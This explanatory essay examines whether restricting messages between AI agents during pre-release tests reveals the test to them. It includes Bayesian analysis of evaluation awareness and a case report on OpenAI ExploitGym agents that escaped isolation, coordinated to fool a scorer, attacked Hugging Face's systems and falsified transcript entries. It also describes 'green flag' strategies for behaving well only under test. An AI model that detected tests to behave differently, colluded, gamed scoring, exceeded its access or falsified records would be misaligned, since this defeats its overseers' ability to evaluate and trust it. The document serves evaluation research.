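# Whether restricting communication between AI agents during tests reveals the test

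## How testers restrict messages between agents, and what an agent can notice

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers now often run several agents together and let them write to one another. When developers test such a group before release, they sometimes use *communication restrictions*, which means they rewrite, shorten, limit or block the agents' messages. They do this partly because they worry that agents will pool clues that they are in a test, or agree on how to behave in one. But if agents can write to each other freely in real use, or *deployment*, the restriction makes the test differ from deployment, and an agent could take that difference as a clue that it is being tested.

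Take five coding agents that maintain the payment system of an online shop. One handles payments, one refunds, one the database and one the checkout page, and the fifth reviews the others' work. In deployment they share a message board. Before release, the developer puts the same five agents into a copy of the shop with invented customers, and leaves what looks like the password to the live customer database in a file, to see whether any of them uses it. Early in the test the refunds agent posts this:

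> The customer table has only 40 rows and every order has the same date, so this looks like a sandbox. Refunds are still off by a cent. Can someone check the rounding in refund.py?

A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for trying out software. The message is awkward to handle because it mixes a clue about the test with ordinary work.

Real teams look much like this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature in which a lead agent hands out work and its teammates write to each other by name. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends starting with three to five teammates, and one of its suggested uses has five of them argue over why an app keeps closing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working on one codebase, and TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports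 that an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 agents build a prototype operating system over eight days. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that interact through direct channels or by modifying a shared environment. The shop's agents do both, since they share the code as well as the board.

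### Why it matters whether agents recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. If the five agents leave the password alone only because they recognise the test, the developer can't infer from the result how they would behave in deployment, because agents that use the password every time in deployment would have produced the same result.

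A model can learn to behave differently in tests than in deployment. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluation settings, and it then wrote them more often there than in deployment settings. It is harder to establish whether released models do something similar with behaviour that matters. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic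 concedes this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Such counts include only *verbalised awareness*, which is what a model states in its reasoning or output. They are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without stating it.

A model can also defeat tests without recognising any of them. *Deployment Awareness* describes a strategy in which the model behaves as intended by default and deviates only when it is confident that it is deployed. Such a model could defeat a test that uses a restricted board, even if the restriction didn't look like a sign of testing, as long as an unrestricted board looked like deployment.

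Agents *collude* when they coordinate against the wishes of the people who run them. They can do this without being instructed to. *Colosseum* (2026) classes collusion as unprompted when a coalition departs from the group's objective and its prompts don't tell it to. In the shop, the collusion at issue is agents coordinating to recognise the test and respond to it.

One agent may notice a clue and tell the rest. If each of the five agents has an independent 10% chance of spotting the odd order dates, at least one will spot them in about 41% of tests (1 − 0.9⁵) and can tell the other four in a single post. Agents built on the same model probably notice the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. Clues can be quite specific. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that agents recognised ExploitGym, a well-known public test environment, during OpenAI's evaluations of July 2026.

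The agents may also agree on a common response, for instance if the database agent posts "nobody touch that password until we know more". But they can respond alike without agreeing to. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model came online together, and 18 of them gave a new branch of the code the same name. No restriction on messages would prevent such a match, which Anthropic attributes to how little such agents vary when their circumstances are the same.

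### What each restriction does to a message

The table shows what the other four agents would receive of the refunds agent's post.

| Restriction | What arrives |
| :- | :- |
| Paraphrasing | "Refund totals still differ by one cent; please review how refund.py rounds. The customer table holds 40 rows with identical order dates, which suggests a sandbox." |
| Redaction | "Refunds are still off by a cent. Can someone check the rounding in refund.py?" |
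| Bandwidth limit (60 characters) | "The customer table has only 40 rows and every order has the" |
| Channel isolation | Nothing |

*Paraphrasing* means rewriting each message in other words before the recipient sees it, usually with another language model. As the table shows, the clue survives, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. But paraphrasing can break a code in the wording, such as an agreement that a post ending in a question mark means "this is a test". Researchers call such hidden signalling steganography. Agents can also collude unseen in other ways. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues in which agents colluded through true statements, each harmless on its own, with the signal in their sequence. A paraphraser that preserves meaning should let that sequence through. Paraphrasing does leave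 a trace in the style, because five agents' posts all read as if the same person wrote them.

*Redaction* is the deletion of chosen parts of a message before delivery. It stops the refunds agent's clue if the filter detects it, but a remark about 40 rows looks harmless. If the filter leaves a marker where the text was, every reader can see that something was removed. Without a marker, the message reads normally until the refunds agent refers back to "the dates I mentioned" and the other agents can't find any dates.

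A shared board also complicates both measures because the refunds agent can reread its own post. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting text into a model's own earlier replies or reasoning, then asking the model whether all of it was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its usual preferences, depending on where the text went, and never flagged an untouched reply. Models flagged text as foreign mainly because its style didn't match. In a separate set of coding transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. These rates do not carry over to the other four agents, because they are reading a colleague's message and have no memory of writing it.

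A *bandwidth limit* caps the number, length or frequency of messages. In the table, the clue arrives but the request about rounding is lost, which is the opposite of what the tester wants. An agent that knows the limit would write more concisely, but "Looks like a sandbox" takes only 20 characters. One bit of information can settle whether this is a test, while a useful bug report needs far more. A cap therefore tends to disrupt the agents' work before it disrupts collusion, though it may still prevent a long negotiation over what to do.

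A cap can cause messages that break off, refusal notices and unexplained waits. An agent may read such a fault as a sign of a test. In a transcript from *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, the model GLM 5.2 could not fetch a file because the proxy (the relay to the outside network) was broken, and it reasoned that it was in a benchmark task. This is only one transcript, and it involved a broken tool rather than a blocked message. Faults also happen in deployment. Anthropic documents that in Claude Code, a sender receives an error whenever the software fails to write to a teammate's mailbox.

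With *channel isolation*, the tester removes a route agents could use to communicate, for example by taking away the board or running the refunds agent alone. The agents then can't pass the clue on directly, but they could still leave comments in the shared code. In an Anthropic experiment, agents coordinated through a route that remained open. Between three and eight agents competed as sellers with identical costs. With a private back-channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public listings board.

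An isolated agent can notice that something is missing. Its instructions may mention a board that it has no tool to open. Claude Code also keeps a file of team members that any teammate can read. If a tester cut off messages but left a file like that in place, the refunds agent could see the names of four teammates but would never get a reply from them.

Agents can suspect a test even when their communication is unrestricted. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) ran groups of five agents in a simulated company's chat workspace, where the agents could write to each other. Counting each agent in each run separately, 90 of 350 (26%) said that the situation, the people or the data were constructed, and two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90. Some pointed to a strange author name on a message or to a timestamp, and others doubted that their colleagues were real. A tester therefore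 needs to know how much suspicion a restriction adds to a level that may already be high.

### Channels within a team and between runs

The message board is a *within-team channel*, which connects agents working on the same task. A *between-run channel* connects agents in separate test runs that the tester intends to be independent. Suppose the developer runs the five-agent test 100 times. If an agent in run 57 can read a note that an agent in run 12 left in a download folder, the folder is a between-run channel.

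Closing the channel between runs is ordinary experimental practice. The developer wants to estimate how often a team uses the password, and the usual margin of error assumes that one run's outcome does not affect another's. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as it would be for independent runs, so the 100 runs give an estimate about as precise as nine independent runs would.

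This closure need not look odd to the agents either. One shop's team would never meet another shop's team in deployment, so it wouldn't expect to hear from one. An exception is Claude Code, which in early August 2026 gained messaging between sessions that a user runs separately on one computer, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*. A model familiar with the feature might look for other sessions, though it would find none if the user had only one open.

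Closing the board is another matter, because the five agents would have it in deployment.

### Two ways a restriction can spoil a test

Restricting messages can distort a test's result if agents infer from the restriction that they are in a test and then change their behavior. If they recognize the test but behave the same way, the result still holds. Taraz and colleagues found no clear change in behavior in their workspace. Among the agents with a motive to mislead, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test made false or misleading statements, compared with 66 of the 89 that voiced no awareness of one. Those numbers rule out a large effect, but not a modest one.

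A restriction can also change what agents do even when they don't suspect a test. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations agents meet in testing and in deployment. Suppose the payments agent is about to use the password. On an open board, the reviewing agent might object, and the payments agent might stop. Without the board, the payments agent receives no objection, and the team looks worse than it is. The restriction could just as easily make the team look better than it is, if in deployment the database agent would have talked a hesitant colleague into using the password.

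Anthropic reports a case in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without a communication channel or any other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic reports no matched run with a channel, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the agents need not have suspected a test to behave this way. Milder restrictions can also impair coordination. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) says that when team members hold different pieces of evidence, the message format must preserve the information needed for the joint decision, the sender must select the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. A short cap on message length can make the format inadequate even when every agent selects and uses evidence correctly.

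Concealing the restriction better helps reduce suspicion but does not restore the missing objection. Applying the same restriction in deployment would address both problems, though it might hinder the team's work. In practice, a tester may struggle to tell which problem has occurred, because an agent that silently recognised the test leaves the same transcript as one that did not recognise it.

### Restrictions in deployment

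Deployed systems also restrict messages, for reasons unrelated to tests. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier reviews every message between agents for security, and blocked messages never reach the recipient. Anthropic says the software can deliver, hold or refuse messages between separate sessions. According to MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026), only text passes between those sessions, not files, permissions or conversation history. A shop would have privacy reasons to remove card numbers from its agents' posts.

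Designers also restrict messages to reduce the amount of text that models must process. *BANDMAS* (2026) reviews methods that drop agents, links or whole rounds of discussion to reduce communication. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent collaboration, includes an option that replaces free text with a fixed form containing a line on the sender's state, a line of observations and one short sentence, with checks that reject invented quantities. These are research systems, so they show that designers have reasons to want such limits, but not how many products have them.

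An agent that often sees blocked messages in deployment has less reason to treat one as a sign of a test. How much less depends on how often messages are blocked in deployment and in tests. It also matters what the filter removes. Suppose the shop's deployed filter removes card numbers and the tester's filter removes remarks about order dates. The five agents will see gaps in both settings, but in the test the gaps will appear where an agent had begun to doubt that the shop was real.

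## What probability theory says about the trade-off

Restricting messages can raise or lower agents' suspicion that they are being tested. It keeps the refunds agent's clue from the other four agents, but if deployed agents rarely meet such a restriction, the restriction itself gives all five a new clue. A tester can weigh these two effects using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

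The rule is easiest to use with odds. An agent that sees a 10% chance of being in a test has odds of 1 to 9. It multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio* of what it observes, which is how many times more probable the observation is in a test than in deployment:

posterior odds of a test = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose agents find a very small customer table in 60% of tests and in 30% of deployments, since new shops also have few customers. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the agent's odds of being in a test rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. An observation that is equally common in both settings has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

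### Pooled clues against a closed board

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the shop's five agents starts with a 10% probability that it is in a test, then finds one clue with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply. On an open board, the agents share all five clues, so the combined ratio is 2⁵ = 32 and each agent reaches odds of 32:9, or a probability of 32/41 (78%). If the tester closes the board, each agent has only its own clue and reaches 18%.

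The 18% figure assumes that a closed board is uninformative, which is true only if tests close the board as often as deployments do. If tests always close it and 5% of deployments do, a closed board has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20. Each isolated agent then multiplies its prior odds of 1/9 by 2 for its own clue and by 20 for the closed board, which gives a probability of 40/49, or 82%. Closing the board to limit suspicion would then make every agent more suspicious than if they had pooled their clues. If half of deployments close the board, the ratio is only 2 and each agent reaches 4/13, or 31%, so the restriction does limit suspicion.

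At the break-even, an isolated agent's evidence equals the pooled evidence. If r is the likelihood ratio of the restriction, then 2r = 32, so r = 16, and 1/16 of deployments is 6.25%. Closing the board lowers suspicion if more than 6.25% of deployments also close it, and raises suspicion if fewer do. The prior cancels, so the break-even is the same for an agent that starts with a 1% suspicion of a test, though its suspicion would be much lower in both cases (24% after pooling and 29% when isolated, with 5% of deployments restricting). An agent that knows some deployments close the board and tests never do would also count an open board as slight evidence of a test, which moves the break-even to 1/17, or 5.9%.

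With n agents and clues of ratio k, the break-even ratio is k to the power n − 1, so it grows exponentially with team size. Two agents with clues of ratio 2 break even when half of deployments restrict communication. Ten such agents break even when only 1 in 512 does, because their pooled clues are stronger evidence than almost any restriction.

The analysis above covers channel isolation, which stops the clues completely. A paraphraser that preserves meaning lets them through. If the agents notice the rewriting, and rewriting is 20 times as common in tests as in deployment, they can treat both the pooled clues and the restriction as evidence of a test. The odds that they are in a test are then 1/9 × 32 × 20 = 640/9, which is a probability of 640/649, or about 99%.

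But agents may not notice a restriction, and then they learn little from it. Suppose they notice redaction in 20% of tests and mistake an ordinary gap for redaction in 5% of deployments. An agent that thinks it sees redaction then has evidence for a test, with a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05 = 4, even if no deployment redacts anything. An agent that sees no sign of redaction has slight evidence for deployment, with a ratio of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84.

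### Clues that overlap

The calculation assumes that all five agents find a clue, post it, and believe one another, and that they know how often tests and deployments restrict messages. It also assumes independence, meaning that within a test or a deployment, one agent finding a clue doesn't change the chance that another will. This is doubtful for five agents built on the same model and working on the same shop. If all five notice the small customer table, the four posts after the first add no evidence.

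When clues overlap, each new post counts only for what it adds to earlier posts. The table shows the results if the five posts together are worth fewer than five independent clues.

| Independent clues the posts are worth | Belief in a test after pooling | Deployments that must close the board before closing it in tests lowers suspicion |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 78% | More than 6.25% |
| 4 | 64% | More than 12.5% |
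| 3 | 47% | More than 25% |
| 2 | 31% | More than 50% |
| 1 | 18% | Closing it cannot lower suspicion |

As far as clues are concerned, testers therefore gain least from isolating a team of copies of one model, but isolation would still stop the copies from negotiating a common response.

### An open board as proof of deployment

If tests always close the board, an agent that finds it open knows it is deployed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, gains from such proof. In the paper's example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. The misaligned assistant gains only by writing insecure code in deployment.

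If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, it does best by writing insecure code about once in every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it produces about ten security holes in deployment. So the tests catch it most of the time and limit the harm it does when they don't.

If a large enough share of real tasks contain something that never appears in a test, the assistant's best policy is to write secure code until it sees that thing. It then passes every test, however many are run. Kovařík and colleagues call this waiting for a "green flag". An open board could be that flag. If tests always close the board and 95% of deployments leave it open, five agents that use the password only on an open board would pass every test and could use the password in 95% of deployments.

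*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) has a result more favourable to testers. It models a developer who tests an AI while obscuring whether each task is real, and finds that tests can still screen out a misaligned AI that sees partly revealing information. A closed board is partly revealing if some deployments also close theirs. An open board is the greater danger in this example because, if no test ever includes one, an AI that sees it can be certain the task is real.

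### How well any agent could tell the two apart

The 6.25% break-even applies when all five agents find their clue, which is an unlucky case for the tester. If each clue turns up in 60% of tests, all five turn up in only 8% of them (0.6⁵). In the other tests, at least one agent finds nothing, which is evidence that the agents are in deployment.

A measure that covers every case is the *total variation distance* between what agents observe in tests and what they observe in deployment. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two settings give to the same event. It is 0 if the settings look identical and 1 if nothing seen in one ever occurs in the other. If a test and a deployment are equally likely beforehand, the best possible detector is right with probability

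(1 + total variation distance) / 2

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on how well an evaluator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one by any method, including methods that don't use Bayes' rule. The same mathematics applies to an agent trying to tell a test from a deployment.

A single clue that appears in 60% of tests and 30% of deployments has a distance of 0.3, so the best guess from it is right 65% of the time. If five agents each look for an independent clue of this kind and share what they find on an open board, the best rule is to guess "test" when at least three have found theirs. That happens in 68% of tests and 16% of deployments, so the distance is 0.52 and the guess is right 76% of the time. Srivastava also proves an upper limit on the combined distance of independent observations. For five observations with a distance of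 0.3 each, the limit is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, so a guess can be right at most 92% of the time.

Pooling observations can only magnify a difference that already exists between the test and real deployment. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves, for independent samples, that if the distance between the two is exactly zero for one sample, it remains zero for any number of samples. Five agents in a perfectly matched test could share observations indefinitely and learn nothing about whether they were being tested.

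If the board is closed in every test and in 5% of deployments, the distance is 0.95. An isolated agent could then guess correctly 97.5% of the time, compared with 76% for five agents sharing their clues. On this measure, closing the board makes tests harder to recognise only if more than about 38% of deployments also close it. This threshold counts an open board as evidence too. It is much higher than 6.25% because every agent sees the closed board in every test, whereas it is rare for all five agents to have a clue.

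This accuracy figure depends on the equal starting odds. An agent with a 10% prior that it is being tested would be right 90% of the time by always guessing "deployment", even if it couldn't tell tests from deployment.

The distance also limits how much the agents' behaviour can differ between the two settings. Their actions depend on what they observe, so if the distance is 0.1, the rate at which the same team uses the password can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is true whether or not any agent suspects a test. A distance of 0.95 allows a difference of up to 95 points, though the agents may still behave the same way in both settings.

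Testers can estimate part of the distance from logs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts tasks into categories fixed in advance, counts how often each category occurs in evaluation and in deployment, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. A tester could do the same with open boards, rewritten posts and refusal notices as the categories. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low, because two posts in the same category may still look different to an agent.

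### The same filter in both settings, or only in tests

If the tester filters the messages in tests and the developer applies the same filter in deployment, the total variation distance between the two sets of messages cannot increase. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*. An agent with the original messages could run the filter itself, so it can always guess whether it is being tested at least as well as an agent that receives only the filtered versions.

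A filter that runs only in tests has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent posts a remark about odd data in 20% of tests and 5% of deployments, and the filter deletes every such remark.

| Filter | Distance | Best guess is right |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| Tests only, leaving a visible marker | 0.20 | 60% |
| Tests only, leaving no trace | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| Tests and deployment, leaving a visible marker | 0.15 | 57.5% |
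| Tests and deployment, leaving no trace | 0 | 50% |

If the tests-only filter leaves a visible marker, it does worse than no filter, because it replaces a remark that sometimes occurs in deployment with a marker that never does. If it leaves no trace, it removes most of the distance between tests and deployment. A small distance remains because agents still sometimes talk about odd data in deployment but now never do in tests. A filter that deleted only three in four of the remarks in tests, again without a trace, would match the 5% rate in deployment and reduce the distance to zero.

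Instructing agents is a poor substitute for filtering what they read. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to software that strips secrets from retrieved text before a model reads it. If the remaining text carries no information about the secret beyond what the policy permits, neither can the model's output. Asking the model to keep the secret doesn't guarantee this, because the secret is still in its input. Asking agents to ignore remarks about sandboxes has the same weakness, because the remarks stay on the board.

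The guarantee for a shared filter covers the messages agents receive, but not what they find when they act on those messages. Suppose that during a test, the refunds agent asks a colleague how many customers there are, and the filter blocks the question. The agent might then open the customer table and count 40 rows. In deployment, the same filter would lead it to a table with thousands of rows. A filter that is identical in both settings can therefore still lead agents to look at data that differs between them.

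### Two effects in one gap

The tester wants to know how far the tested rate of password use is from the deployed rate. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts. In one of its worked examples, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and separate evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points. The deployed rate would then be 25%, so a developer who had promised to keep the rate below 10% would break that promise despite passing the test.

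For a test that closes the board and otherwise reproduces the deployed shop, the gap has two parts:

tested rate − deployed rate = channel effect + suspicion effect

The channel effect is how much closing the board changes password use if the agents stay as suspicious as they are in deployment. The suspicion effect is how much password use changes further when their suspicion rises to its level in the test.

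Suppose the deployed team uses the password in 20% of runs. Closing the board raises this to 30%, because the reviewing agent can no longer object. Suspicion of a test then lowers it to 12%. The channel effect is +10 percentage points and the suspicion effect is −18, so the test understates the deployed rate by 8 points. If suspicion had lowered the rate only to 20%, the two effects would have cancelled and the test result would have matched the deployed rate by luck, but it might not match for the next model.

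The channel effect could be large for reasons unrelated to collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents need free-form communication to cope with varied tasks, and that it also makes secret collusion possible.

The split can depend on which change comes first, because the two effects can interact. If suspicion comes first, while the board is still open, the agents might warn one another, and the rate might fall from 20% to 5%. Closing the board would then raise it to 12%. The total change is still −8 points, but suspicion accounts for −15 and closing the board for +7. A tester who reports one split should state which change came first.

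Suspicion matters here only to the extent that it differs between tests and deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that if the tasks are the same in both settings, any suspicion they provoke would probably also arise in deployment, so the evaluation would still represent deployment reasonably well. A closed board is part of the environment rather than the task, so this argument applies to it only if deployed teams encounter closed boards about as often as tested teams do.

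Running more copies of the same test can't reveal the gap or its parts. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over test-like and deployment-like contexts doesn't determine the gap. With an equal mix of the two, a model that misbehaves in every test-like context and never in deployment-like ones has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. A gap also doesn't show that a model recognised anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an AI Security Institute finding that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

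Even an experiment that manipulates awareness directly can mix the two kinds of effect. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences in which a model wrote about being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They fixed the activity of these neurons at its average in the rest of the reasoning. Before the intervention, the rate of statements about being tested ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across several models and benchmarks. Doing this to 5,000 neurons cut the rate to at most 1.4%.

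In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell too. Feng and colleagues found that the model's statements about being in a test explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from parts of the neurons' output that promote refusal directly. Closing a message board is far cruder than intervening on neurons, so testers have even less reason to attribute the whole change in behaviour to suspicion of a test.

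Testers can't simply sort runs by suspicion either, because an agent may not voice it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried several kinds of tools for predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, but none was reliable. To separate the channel effect from the suspicion effect, testers therefore need a randomised experiment that varies the two independently.

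### Agents that depart from the calculation

Language models may not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical numerical data under different framings, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents were more likely to reach an affirmative conclusion when the framing matched something they already believed, and some searched more or chose a different analysis. An agent that already doubts the shop might therefore read a closed board as confirmation, while another would assume that the software had failed. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes each agent by how it departs from an ideal Bayesian observer, such as by integrating evidence imperfectly or choosing almost at random.

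Some departures from probability theory would leave the break-even unchanged. Suppose agents underweight all evidence, treating a ratio of 20 as if it were its square root, about 4.5. If 5% of deployments restrict communication, the isolated agent then puts the probability of a test at 41% instead of 82%, and agents on the open board put it at 39% instead of 78%. Isolation is still slightly worse for the tester, and the break-even is still a ratio of 16. The break-even moves only if agents treat the two kinds of evidence differently. If they underweight only the closed board and take their colleagues' clues at full strength, the isolated agent reaches 50% and the pooling agents reach 78%, so closing the board is clearly better for the tester.

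A stronger objection is that agents don't know how often deployed systems restrict messages. They learn about deployment mostly from training data, which may be out of date or describe products unlike the one they are running in. Suppose an agent thinks the share of deployments that close the board is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. It should average the two rates, which gives 27.5% and a ratio of only 3.6. When isolated, it would reach 45%, well below the 78% from pooling.

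Even slight uncertainty about how often deployed systems close the board weakens the restriction as evidence of a test. An agent that gives a 97% chance to the rate being 5% and a 3% chance to it being 50% has an average estimate of 6.35%, which is above the 6.25% break-even. So restriction backfires only if agents are confident that closed boards are rare in deployment. Such agents would be suspicious even if they were wrong and many deployed systems did close the board.

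Finally, an agent may recognise a test and carry on as before. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that most of their measures of evaluation awareness were only weakly linked. Only one of 15 correlations was significant, but it was a strong one between how well a model detected tests and how well its safety behaviour held up when the framing changed. The study therefore gives testers little reason to assume that detecting a test does not affect behaviour.

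Across 35 of the models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response. It fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt stated that the situation was real, so the models were not behaving better only because they thought they were being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, found that a note stating that the task was an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all models. But an explicit note is a much stronger sign of a test than a closed board, and neither experiment involved agents writing to one another.

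Whether a rise in suspicion changes behaviour may also depend on where it starts and ends. Suppose the payments agent would use the password only if it thought a test less likely than deployment. It puts the probability of a test at 78% after pooling and 82% when isolated, so it leaves the password alone in both cases and the tester learns nothing about how it would behave in deployment. If half of deployments also closed the board, the isolated agent would put the probability at 31%, so it would use the password and the test would catch it.

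## A case report: OpenAI's test agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from the public benchmark ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own run, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to each other. Their messages show what test agents may tell one another when they can communicate between runs.

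Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and an outside investigation released the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts contain small entries that agents had falsified as experiments.

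### How the isolation failed

The isolation had failed before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using these notes as a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a board, and advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages. It resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

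In the first message on the main board, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the attack, agents entered the company's production systems and copied private data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

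For nearly two weeks, anyone who relied on the test's design would have treated these runs as independent when they weren't. METR randomly sampled 30 agents from its transcripts and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Such links make a test's results less precise, as in the shop example, but neither report gives the correlation between ExploitGym results, so the amount of precision lost is unknown.

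Communication between agents causes a second problem in a test of ability. OpenAI's ExploitGym score is supposed to measure what one agent can do. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. If an agent used the board during a run, its score would therefore reflect the group's ability as well as its own.

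### What the agents pooled

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the software. As METR understands OpenAI's setup, they could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they believed a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

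The belief was reasonable because, according to METR, the task instructions claimed that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents reached the internet and read ExploitGym's paper and public code, which describe a check of this kind. An isolated agent could have formed the same belief from its instructions alone.

Agents used the board to spread the belief and organise work around it. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, most of them meant to make a cheat look legitimate. Agents also warned new arrivals not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought the scorer would search each transcript for the flag's first appearance. OpenAI says that because of the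 belief, many agents were still working on the attack days after they had the right flag, with no gain in score.

METR also examined why agents joined the attack. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag every reason each agent expressed.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | :- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
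| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these tags in detail. The tags overlap heavily, so the 97 agents may not all have joined mainly to learn about the scorer. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

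OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents' main reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. On either account, the agents pooled mostly knowledge of how to pass the test. That is collusion on how to respond to a test, unlike the refunds agent's post, which would help its colleagues recognise one.

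### Why one error lasted and others did not

Some of the agents' shared errors were short-lived. Their virtual computers sometimes reset without warning. An early theory was that they were short of memory, but it lost support when agents with plenty of free memory also reported resets. Another agent forecast when the next wave of resets would come, and other agents quickly refuted the forecast after it failed. Pooling information did not always help. A later agent predicted a wave from the interval between two earlier ones and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but that wave didn't arrive on time either.

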